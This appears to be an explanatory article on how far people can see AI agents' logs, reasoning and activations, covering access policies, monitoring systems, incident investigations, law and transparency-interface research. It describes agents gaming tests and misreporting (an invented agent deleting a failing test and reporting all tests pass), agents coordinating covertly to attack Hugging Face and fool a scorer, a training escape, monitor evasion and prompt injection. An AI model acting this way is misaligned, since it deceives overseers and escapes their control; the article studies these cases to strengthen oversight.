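# What a human operator can see of an AI agent's internal state, and what can stay hidden

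## What is an agent's internal state, and how can it be out of sight?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, with little human input between them, by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database. Its operator is the person who gives it the task and is supposed to supervise it. When an agent works alone for hours, the operator's job changes. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from carrying out the task to overseeing it, which means understanding what the agent did and checking the result.

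To do that, the operator needs some knowledge of the agent's internal state, meaning everything that determines what the agent does next. This includes the numbers inside the model's network, the reasoning text the model writes before it acts, the notes it keeps in files and the messages it exchanges with other agents. Some parts are ordinary text files that anyone with the right password can open. Others exist only while the network is computing, or are stored on the servers of a company that does not share them.

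Researchers often call a person and an AI system working together a human-AI team. Hughes and Habli (2026) point out in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* that the term covers both a guard using face recognition to admit staff to a building and two people flying a photographic mission with an AI crew member. An operator supervising an agent is a narrower arrangement, in which the agent does most of the work and the operator is responsible for it.

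### The agent loop

An agent has two main parts. The model is a neural network that produces text. The harness is a conventional program that supplies the model with text and carries out its requests. *How Claude Code works*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, to its coding agent, describes the two parts as "models that reason and tools that act". Without tools, the model can only answer in words.

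The two take turns. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that control robots, sets out the cycle, which coding agents share:

1. The harness gathers the context: the operator's request, standing instructions and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model reads the context, usually reasons in text, and picks an action by writing a tool call, which is a short structured request such as a command to run.
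3. The harness executes the call and appends the result to the context.
4. The cycle repeats until the model writes a response with no tool call in it. That response ends the task.

The model receives the whole history again on every call, as GitHub's *The agent loop* explains for the company's own agent. So anything the model can use at step 40 about step 12 has to be in the text that the harness passes back. Some of that text doesn't come from the operator, such as the reminders and project instructions that Claude Code adds of its own. More elaborate agents have more stages. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counts eight, including retrieval from a memory store and a reflection stage in which the model reviews its own output.

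Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an operator asking an agent to fix failing software tests, which are short programs that check whether another program behaves as intended. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the relevant files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. All three pass. It then tells the operator, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The model wrote that sentence, and no step in the basic loop compares it with the results the test program produced, although whoever sets up the agent can add such a check.

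During a long job, the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, can fill up. The harness then replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may not survive. An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context, and it receives only the subagent's final response. In both cases, the agent that writes the closing report may be working from a summary of what happened.

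### An invented example

Suppose a hotel chain employee asks an agent to move the chain's booking service to a new server. On the new server, 211 of the service's 212 tests pass. The failing test checks that two guests cannot book the same room for the same night. The agent deletes that test, runs the rest, and reports: "The booking service is running on the new server. All tests pass."

The report is literally correct, because every remaining test passes. But the chain may now be running a service that double-books rooms.

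### The layers of the record

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, an overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists four things that an overseer, such as the employee, could examine: the model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its external actions, and its communication with other AI systems. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks the evidence about reasoning by how close it is to the model's computation, and notes that each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. Combining the two schemes and adding the agent's memory files gives seven layers.

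The outermost layer is the final report, in this case two cheerful sentences. The action log beneath it records tool calls and their results. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the operator's machine. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a joint exercise of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, explains that such a log is useful because each action is a separate entry, so a reader can trace a piece of information from where the agent got it to where the agent took it. The hotel's log would contain the failed test, the deletion and the second run.

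The log can also be incomplete or altered. If the agent runs a script that deletes the test, the log may hold only the script's name and whatever it printed. An agent with command-line access can also, if its permissions allow, run any command the operator could, which might include one that edits a log stored on the same machine.

If several agents share the job, their messages form another layer. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which agents write directly to one another's mailboxes, which are stored as files. The operator can open any team member's transcript, but has to know which one to open. Memory files, the notes an agent keeps for later sessions, are a further layer. Anthropic stores them as plain text that the operator can read, edit or delete, but the agent decides what to save. After the hotel job, a note might read "double-booking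 test unreliable on new server", and the next session would start from it. Operators can read both layers because current systems happen to use text for them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) raises the possibility that future systems will store memories in formats that people cannot easily read.

The chain of thought is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. The operator of a commercial agent generally gets only a summary of it, if anything. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, no setting returns the original, and on the company's newer models even the summary is off unless the customer's software requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement for its own models. The raw text is available for models that people can download and run themselves, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains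 how to return it for one of these. A summary can leave out the original's hesitations and changes of mind, and Li and colleagues add that it can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

The lowest level of an agent's internal state is its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They are closest to what produces the next action, but a person can't interpret them by looking at them. Specialists read them with tools such as probes, which are small classifiers that each test for one property.

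| Layer | Who or what writes it | Can the agent shape it? | How hard is it for a person to read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | The model | Yes, completely | Easy; often a few sentences |
| Action log | The harness | It chooses the actions, and the harness records them; with wide permissions it might alter the file | Readable, but long and technical |
| Messages to other agents | The models that exchange them | Yes | Plain language, spread over several transcripts |
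| Memory files | The model; the operator can edit them | Yes; it can create, change and delete them | Easy |
| Reasoning summary | Usually a second model | Indirectly, through the reasoning that the summary condenses | Easy, where the operator gets one |
| Raw chain of thought | The model | Yes; it is the model's own text | Mostly ordinary language, but it can run to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) |
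| Activations | Nobody; the network computes them | Indirectly, through the text it has read and written so far | Impossible without special tools |

The action log is the only layer of text that neither the agent nor another model writes. This makes it the natural place to check a claim like "all tests pass", but also tedious to read.

### Who is involved

The developer is the company that trains the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it is in the best position to read the reasoning and the activations. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the hotel chain. It picks the interface, decides what the agent may do without asking, and controls how long logs are kept. The operator sees whatever the developer releases and the deployer passes on. These roles can overlap. A freelance programmer running an agent on a laptop is both deployer and operator, and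 a developer whose staff use its own agents fills all three roles.

Evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, test models independently of the developer. Regulators set developers' obligations to the public. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and report catastrophic risk from using those models internally.

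These parties also need the record at different times. Taylor separates auditing a model before release, monitoring it while it works, and investigating after something has gone wrong. An investigator who starts work after the first double booking depends on the records somebody chose to keep months earlier.

### Transparency, monitorability and faithfulness

People use these three words almost interchangeably, and they mean different things.

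Transparency concerns what reaches the operator. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) quotes an older definition by Chen and colleagues, in which transparency is how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. For agents that use tools, Wu and colleagues use the term process transparency, which covers plans, actions, tool use and intermediate states. A screen that lists each of the hotel agent's commands as it runs, including the deletion, provides much of this. The engineering standard IEEE P7001, as cited in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), also requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. That requirement is worthwhile, but it is more practical to treat honesty as a separate question, because an operator can see at once whether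 a screen displays a plan but cannot see whether the plan is honest.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability roughly as the degree to which somebody can catch an agent's misbehaviour from its actions, its chain of thought, or both. The reader of this evidence is often a monitor, a program that flags suspicious steps. A monitor made of a few lines of code could flag an agent that deletes a test file but miss one that rewrites the test so that it always passes. Li and colleagues therefore tie monitorability to a given class of monitors, which must do better than a simple baseline on cases they have not seen before. The baseline is needed because, if 95 runs in 100 are harmless, a monitor that approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches no misbehaviour.

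Faithfulness is the degree to which reasoning text reflects what actually produced the action. Suppose the hotel agent's chain of thought reads "this test is obsolete, so I will remove it", but the agent would have left the test alone if the test had passed. Then the test's failure drove the deletion, and the stated reason is unfaithful. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which a reasoning step is faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. Few people can check this directly, so researchers use substitutes. For example, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether reading the reasoning helps an observer predict what the model will do on a similar input.

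An agent can have one property without the other. The "obsolete" excuse is unfaithful, but the log entry still reveals the deletion. Conversely, the agent might accurately write that the test cannot pass because the new database handles simultaneous requests differently, and a monitor that knows little about databases could see nothing wrong.

### Four ways of being out of sight

Back at the hotel chain, the employee does not know that the test is gone. There are four possible explanations.

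Someone may have withheld a record that could still be produced. The raw chain of thought might contain a plain admission, such as "deleting this will make the run pass", but the developer returns only a summary or nothing, citing reasons that include preventing misuse. The deployer can also withhold the record. If the hotel's IT department gives staff a page with only a progress bar and the final report, the log exists but the employee can't open it.

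Information may also be out of sight because it was never recorded, in which case changing the operator's access rights won't help. The model may have gone from the failed test to the deletion without writing down why, since a model's computation need not all pass through its reasoning text. Its activations would have carried some trace of the cause, but they are gone unless somebody had arranged to save them. The deletion itself may also have gone unrecorded, if a clean-up script removed the file and printed nothing.

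The record may exist but be false. If the agent had written "all 212 tests pass", that would be plainly false. "All tests pass" is harder to classify because it is literally accurate, but it misleads the employee as a false report would. The agent may not have intended to deceive anyone. A subagent could have deleted the test and returned only "tests now passing", a claim the main agent then repeated and couldn't check from its own context. Or the harness could have condensed the early part of the session into a summary that left out the deletion.

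Finally, everything may have been visible but unread. The employee has full access to the log, where the deletion is entry 640 of 900, between two routine file operations. But the agent's report arrived late in the afternoon and looked fine, and the employee didn't read that entry. Wu and colleagues write that to understand how an agent completed a task, users may have to connect information scattered over many actions, tools and outputs.

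Several of these problems can occur in a single run, and fixing one may not help with another or may make it worse. Publishing the raw reasoning would help an employee if the developer had withheld it, but it would give an employee who wasn't reading the log a few thousand more words to read. A more detailed log closes some gaps but takes longer to read. The easiest way to detect the missing test is to compare the test counts, which requires no access to the reasoning. The test program printed that the old server ran 212 tests and the new one ran 211.

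## Who is allowed to read the reasoning and the logs?

The hotel employee can compare the test counts because the action log is on a machine that the hotel controls. The reasoning is usually on the developer's servers, where most commercial models run, so the developer decides who may read what the model wrote before it deleted the test. Customers, the developer's own staff and outside evaluators get very different levels of access.

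### Customers

OpenAI set the pattern of hiding raw reasoning in September 2024 with o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons for the decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to be able to search the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. That only works if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its content policies or to please readers. But reasoning without that training may contain things a company doesn't want its customers to see. OpenAI conceded that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and offered a model-written summary instead.

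In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" as stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. As someone who builds software on language models, he objected to the policy of hiding the reasoning.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model returned the full text of its reasoning. The company switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, customers who needed the full text could still contact the sales team. Google also replaced the raw reasoning in its Gemini developer tools with summaries in May 2025.

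Anthropic's newer models don't return even a summary of their reasoning by default, but they still return a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends this back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it left off. The hotel's own server may therefore hold the agent's complete reasoning about the missing test in a form that nobody at the hotel can read. Anthropic bills the hotel for all of that reasoning, whether or not the hotel can read any of it. Asking the agent to write its reasoning into the answer may not work, because on several recent models such a request can trigger a refusal.

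Several of Anthropic's models can write a progress update for the person watching before a tool call, a short note on what the model just found and what it will do next. These updates are also hidden by default, but a setting still in beta shows them while keeping the reasoning hidden. The customer receives a condensed version of each note, and the model gets its full note back. The model can skip any update, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, when an operator has the most to keep track of. So the hotel employee might see "One test is obsolete; removing it and running the rest", or nothing between two routine updates.

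With open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, the deployer decides who can read the reasoning. If the hotel's IT department ran such a model, it could show the employee every word. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* notes that these models' reasoning can be long and confusing, and suggests that this is probably a good reason to keep it apart from what users normally see. A button marked "show reasoning" would keep it separate while still letting users read it.

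### The developer's own staff

A developer can read everything its models write on its servers, but there is far too much for people to read. OpenAI therefore uses a model to review its staff's sessions with coding agents. The first version of this monitor covered about 99.9% of that traffic and reviewed a session within about 30 minutes, and people saw only the sessions it flagged.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran the monitor for five months over tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, which went to two internal teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents. Many of those alerts came from staff testing the monitor, and no real session reached the highest severity level. The monitor therefore referred fewer than one session in 10,000 to people at OpenAI, and only a model read the agent's reasoning in the rest.

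OpenAI has since added layers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the arrangement as of October 2026:

1. Probes look for patterns in the model's activations.
2. Reviewer models read its reasoning and tool calls.
3. Investigating agents go through the full transcript and decide whether a person should step in.
4. Human responders receive the alert and can act on it.

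The system covers evaluations, OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and all of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards for their behaviour. In September a configuration error let a model in training get onto the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

The extension to training and evaluations matters because people who have the right to read transcripts may not read them. OpenAI could open any transcript from its training runs. It later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May 2026, two months before agents in one of its evaluations used such a board to organise an attack on another company.

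### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can sometimes read reasoning that customers can't. OpenAI has given several outside organisations direct access to its models' reasoning so that they could look for scheming or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), since some cases of either might be visible only there. It also let the UK AI Security Institute read the chain of thought of its internal safety monitors, the models that watch for attempts to misuse its products for biological weapons. Reading a monitor's reasoning is a quick way to find out how to get past it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the institute's evaluations of that model's alignment and its monitorability.

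All of this depends on the developer's consent and sometimes on its government's wishes. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the UK institute lost early access to several models in September 2026. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. Later that month, according to a Politico report that ITPro cites, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

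When the developer does consent, the conditions vary widely. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had no right to disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

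In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a programme of embedded evaluations. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Those of Apollo Research, which will study whether models could covertly work against their developer, seem clearly better than the summer's:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable.
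- Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.
- If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it may publish it only with OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may report that.

Zvi complains that the programme falls well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, they face limits on whom they can talk to, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. The terms did improve between August and November, but OpenAI still chose the questions.

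### Investigators after an incident

The fullest public account of what an investigator gets to read is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers the attack mentioned above. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that each agent was supposed to do alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened.

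They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and a copy of the message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI set the range of dates. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

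An outsider who has to request records must know which ones to request, and that's hard to know before reading them. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, picked simply by whether the agent had touched the message board. With the larger set, they could trace well over 95% of the board's activity to agents in their data, and they substantially revised their report. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some joint project, but it was part of an agent's name.

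Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The investigators found it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

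OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's models, and AISI objected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical to have one frontier model review another's actions and reasoning. If an evaluator relies mostly on a model to do the reading, whoever chooses that model has some influence over what the evaluator notices.

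OpenAI also had a say in what the public could read. It could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, except the scope and terms of the engagement. On intellectual property grounds, it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. As a partial safeguard, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

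A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board. This US agency investigates plane crashes and doesn't need an airline's permission to open the flight recorder. METR itself has argued for wider investigations than this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

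### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that moves a hotel's booking service to a new server would not normally be classed as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts the system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

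| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including those that help to identify risks |
| 13 | Provider | Deployers can interpret the output; the instructions explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | People can oversee the system, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and stop it |
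| 19 | Provider | It keeps the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | It assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keeps the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |

The Act first set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

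None of the five articles mentions reasoning text. Article 12 refers to events. A tool call is plainly an event, but it's unclear whether a paragraph of deliberation is one. The words "under its control" also limit what the articles cover. Suppose a software firm sells a recruitment agent that runs on another company's model. The firm is the provider, and it controls the log of what the agent did. It may also store the encrypted reasoning, but it's unclear whether storing text it can't read counts as control. One could argue that a deployer needs the reasoning to interpret the output, as Article 13 requires, but a provider could reply that a summary is enough.

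Among European rules, the voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to covering access to reasoning text. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators access to any chains of thought from their most capable released models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The AI Act itself lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but neither provision gives operators any access.

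California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, governs what developers of the most advanced models must tell the public and the state. Besides the reports on internal use already mentioned, they must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would often need the reasoning or the logs to recognise such a case, so the law gives it some reason to keep and read them. If a developer removes trade secrets from a document it must publish, it must describe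 and justify the removal as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. The law does not entitle customers to logs or reasoning.

### Do the reasons for withholding hold up?

Copying by competitors is probably the main commercial worry. Reasoning text makes good training material because it contains the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI saying that it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for its November 2026 models. Hiding the text is only a partial defence, since *What Is Reasoning* links to a paper that shows how to extract hidden reasoning from closed models. The worry still seems reasonable for a public service, because a developer can't easily tell an operator who is checking one job from a rival who is collecting millions of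 examples.

This argument is weaker for an evaluator who has an escort and a company laptop, although The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear evaluators' staff could carry secrets to rivals. It also doesn't seem to justify the limit of thirty excerpts, because nobody could train a competitive model on seventy more. The extra excerpts might reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models, but that is a different concern, and an editor could deal with it excerpt by excerpt.

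Unsafe content is also a reason to hide some of the reasoning, but not all of it. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may have worked through part of the method first. Anthropic already has a mechanism for removing only the dangerous passages, which its interface returns as separate encrypted blocks. Whether developers can safely show the rest depends on how often the filter misses something, and they have that data.

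Privacy is a concern for logs at least as much as for reasoning. The hotel agent's log might contain guests' names and the dates of their stays. The employee may already be allowed to see these, but an outside auditor is not, and the longer the hotel keeps the log, the more guest data a break-in could expose. The Hugging Face transcripts raised a similar problem, so Wijk and colleagues left out search terms that would have identified other companies' services. Removing names before sharing a log usually helps, but it can hinder an investigator who needs to know that entries 212 and 640 refer to the same guest.

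The most interesting argument for withholding the reasoning is that some customers who read it will post embarrassing passages, which gives the developer a motive to train the model to write more presentable reasoning. That training would make the reasoning less useful to anyone trying to catch misbehaviour. The worry persists. In September 2026, during a public dispute over whether a new OpenAI model had become harder to monitor, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote of wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as TNW (2026) reports.

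Embarrassment gives a developer a motive to train the reasoning to look good, but the developer can decide not to. Anyone who runs gpt-oss, the open-weight model family OpenAI released in August 2025, can read its raw reasoning, and OpenAI stated that it had not directly trained that reasoning to look good. A small open release attracts less attention than ChatGPT does, so the example doesn't prove that a company could resist more pressure, but it does show that a developer can publish reasoning without training it to look good. Hiding the reasoning doesn't guarantee that a developer will leave it untrained, and customers who never see it can't notice if the developer does train it.

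The case for access is strongest when somebody needs to know why an agent acted. In the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a hacking test, the agents' reasoning and messages suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Someone with only the logs would probably have guessed that the agents were stealing the answers, which is a different problem and calls for a different fix.

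Programmers want the reasoning so they can find out why an agent misread its instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first few lines of the summary on some older models were more detailed than the rest, and this detail was particularly helpful for refining prompts.

Access to the reasoning could also help an operator spot injected instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows it as if it came from the operator. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports on a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other institutions, which lists prompt injection among the kinds of misbehaviour reasoning text can reveal. Suppose the hotel's agent reads a supplier's page and then emails the guest list to a stranger. The log would show the email, but the hidden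 command would be somewhere in the thousands of lines the agent had read. A sentence in the reasoning such as "the page asks me to send the list to this address" would lead the employee straight to it. A summary of the reasoning might be enough if it kept that sentence.

The arguments for withholding an agent's reasoning are fairly good against publishing all of it to everyone, but much weaker against showing it to an investigator under contract. Apart from privacy, they hardly apply to action logs, which mostly record what happened on the customer's own systems. This suggests a compromise in which a designated auditor gets the full data and the developer publishes indicators, such as the share of sessions monitored, the number of alerts at each level of severity, and the time before a person looked at them.

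OpenAI has already published figures of this kind, and they show why the auditor is necessary. About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. To help find out which, an auditor with full access could read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert. But if the auditor read 3,000 such sessions and found nothing wrong, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (at the usual 95% confidence level), which would be 20,000 problems in 20 million sessions. The auditor could do better by choosing sessions where trouble is more likely, such as those in which an agent deleted a test.

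The difficult part is making the auditor independent. The developer currently picks the evaluators, agrees on the questions with them and can decline to invite them back. A legal right of access that began automatically after a serious incident would remove much of this dependence, and investigators would not have to worry that a blunt report might keep them from being invited back.

An auditor who samples sessions would almost certainly miss the hotel's. But the hotel could keep the encrypted reasoning alongside the log. If two guests later turned up for the same room, it could give both records to an auditor and ask Anthropic to decrypt the reasoning for that one job. The hotel would have trouble forging the encrypted reasoning, because Anthropic's system uses it to verify that the text came from Claude. Anthropic would have to agree to this, and somebody at the hotel would have to have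 saved the encrypted blocks after the job, even though the report showed that all tests had passed.

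## What should an interface show, and do people find errors with it?

Even if the hotel employee could open every record that the developer and the hotel's IT department hold, somebody would still have to choose what to show on the screen, because the log of this one job has 900 entries and the employee has other work to do. It makes sense to base that choice on the decisions the employee has to make: whether to let the agent continue, when to step in, and whether to accept the result. These decisions are easier if the employee knows what the agent is doing, why, and what will probably happen next.

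### The transparency model

Researchers who study military robots drew up much the same list more than a decade ago. In 2014 Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. It builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person notices things, understands what they mean together, and then predicts what will happen. A fighter pilot might notice three enemy aircraft flying close together, work out what they are there to do, and predict an attack. The model specifies what an agent should display to support each step, as Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) explain:

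- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, plans and actions. The hotel agent might display "Running the tests on the new server".
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it is working under: "One test fails because the new database handles simultaneous requests differently".
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed, and how uncertain it is: "Without this test, nothing will check for double bookings".

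The hotel employee would probably get the most from level 3, because someone who knows hotels but not databases would see at once that double bookings are a problem. The levels don't depend on one another, so a display can show level 3 without level 2. Chen's group suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Nobody had tested that suggestion when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the research for Australia's defence department in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

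In the model, the goal is calibrated trust, which means accepting the agent's proposals when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. A display that makes people trust the agent more whether it is right or wrong may do harm.

In the original model, information goes from the agent to the person. In the 2018 version, the person also shares goals, reasoning and expectations with the agent, and both keep track of who is responsible for what. For example, if a planning agent displays three constraints and the operator knows that one no longer matters, the operator can tell the agent to ignore it, and the agent then updates its plan and the display. Chen and colleagues thought a chat box might work for this, but only if the person had a lot of training or the agent was very good at understanding ordinary language. Language models have removed that obstacle, so the hotel employee could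 have typed "don't remove any tests" at the start.

### Robots, convoys and base defence

The first series of experiments concerned the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The first group saw the current state of the robot's resources, such as its battery. The second also saw the hazards and helpful features around the robot, which explained why a resource had changed. The third saw all of this plus projected resource levels and markings for uncertainty.

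The students watched six scenarios and answered questions about the robot. On the four questions compared across all the groups, the average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%, and the groups didn't clearly differ on any single question. Workload didn't differ either. On one of three trust scales, trust rose over the session only in the middle group. The two groups with fuller displays did far better when asked why a resource had dropped (86% and 79%, against 31%), but Boyce and colleagues left that question out of the comparison as unfair because the basic display did not contain the answer.

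In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) showed every participant all the displays in turn. This made the comparison more sensitive because each person served as their own control. Adding projections to the status and reasoning helped people understand the robot's reasons and predict its actions, and they trusted it more. Adding uncertainty information brought no further benefit, and workload was the same across displays. However, participants in these experiments only watched the robot and could not correct it. The results therefore concern understanding, and an operator who understands an agent well could still miss its errors.

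The IMPACT project came closer to testing whether people catch errors. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants defended a base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the agent recommended the wrong plan because it had not taken into account information the participant had received from the commander or from intelligence reports.

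| Display | Accepted the recommended plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and projections with their uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

The acceptance and rejection rates come from Bhaskara, and the last column combines them in a ratio of five good plans to three bad ones. A participant who accepted everything would have been right 63% of the time, and people with the basic display did only a little better. The full display clearly improved accuracy, mostly by helping people reject bad plans, and it didn't increase their workload or response time. People using it still accepted about one bad plan in five.

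A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other projections. According to Chen and colleagues, performance was again best with the fullest display, but this time people took longer to decide. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) also warn that displaying uncertainty may reduce trust and make an interface seem harder to use. Lower trust might be appropriate for an agent that is wrong three times in eight, but a manufacturer may not want to sell a display that lowers trust.

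More information can also make people worse at the task. In a third programme, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. It gave one group no reason, another group a short reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third group the same reason with the age of the report, such as one hour. The short reason made people less likely to accept bad recommendations. Adding the age of the report removed this improvement, perhaps because an hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the agent's reasons seemed to help nobody much, and they hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

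### What the reviews conclude

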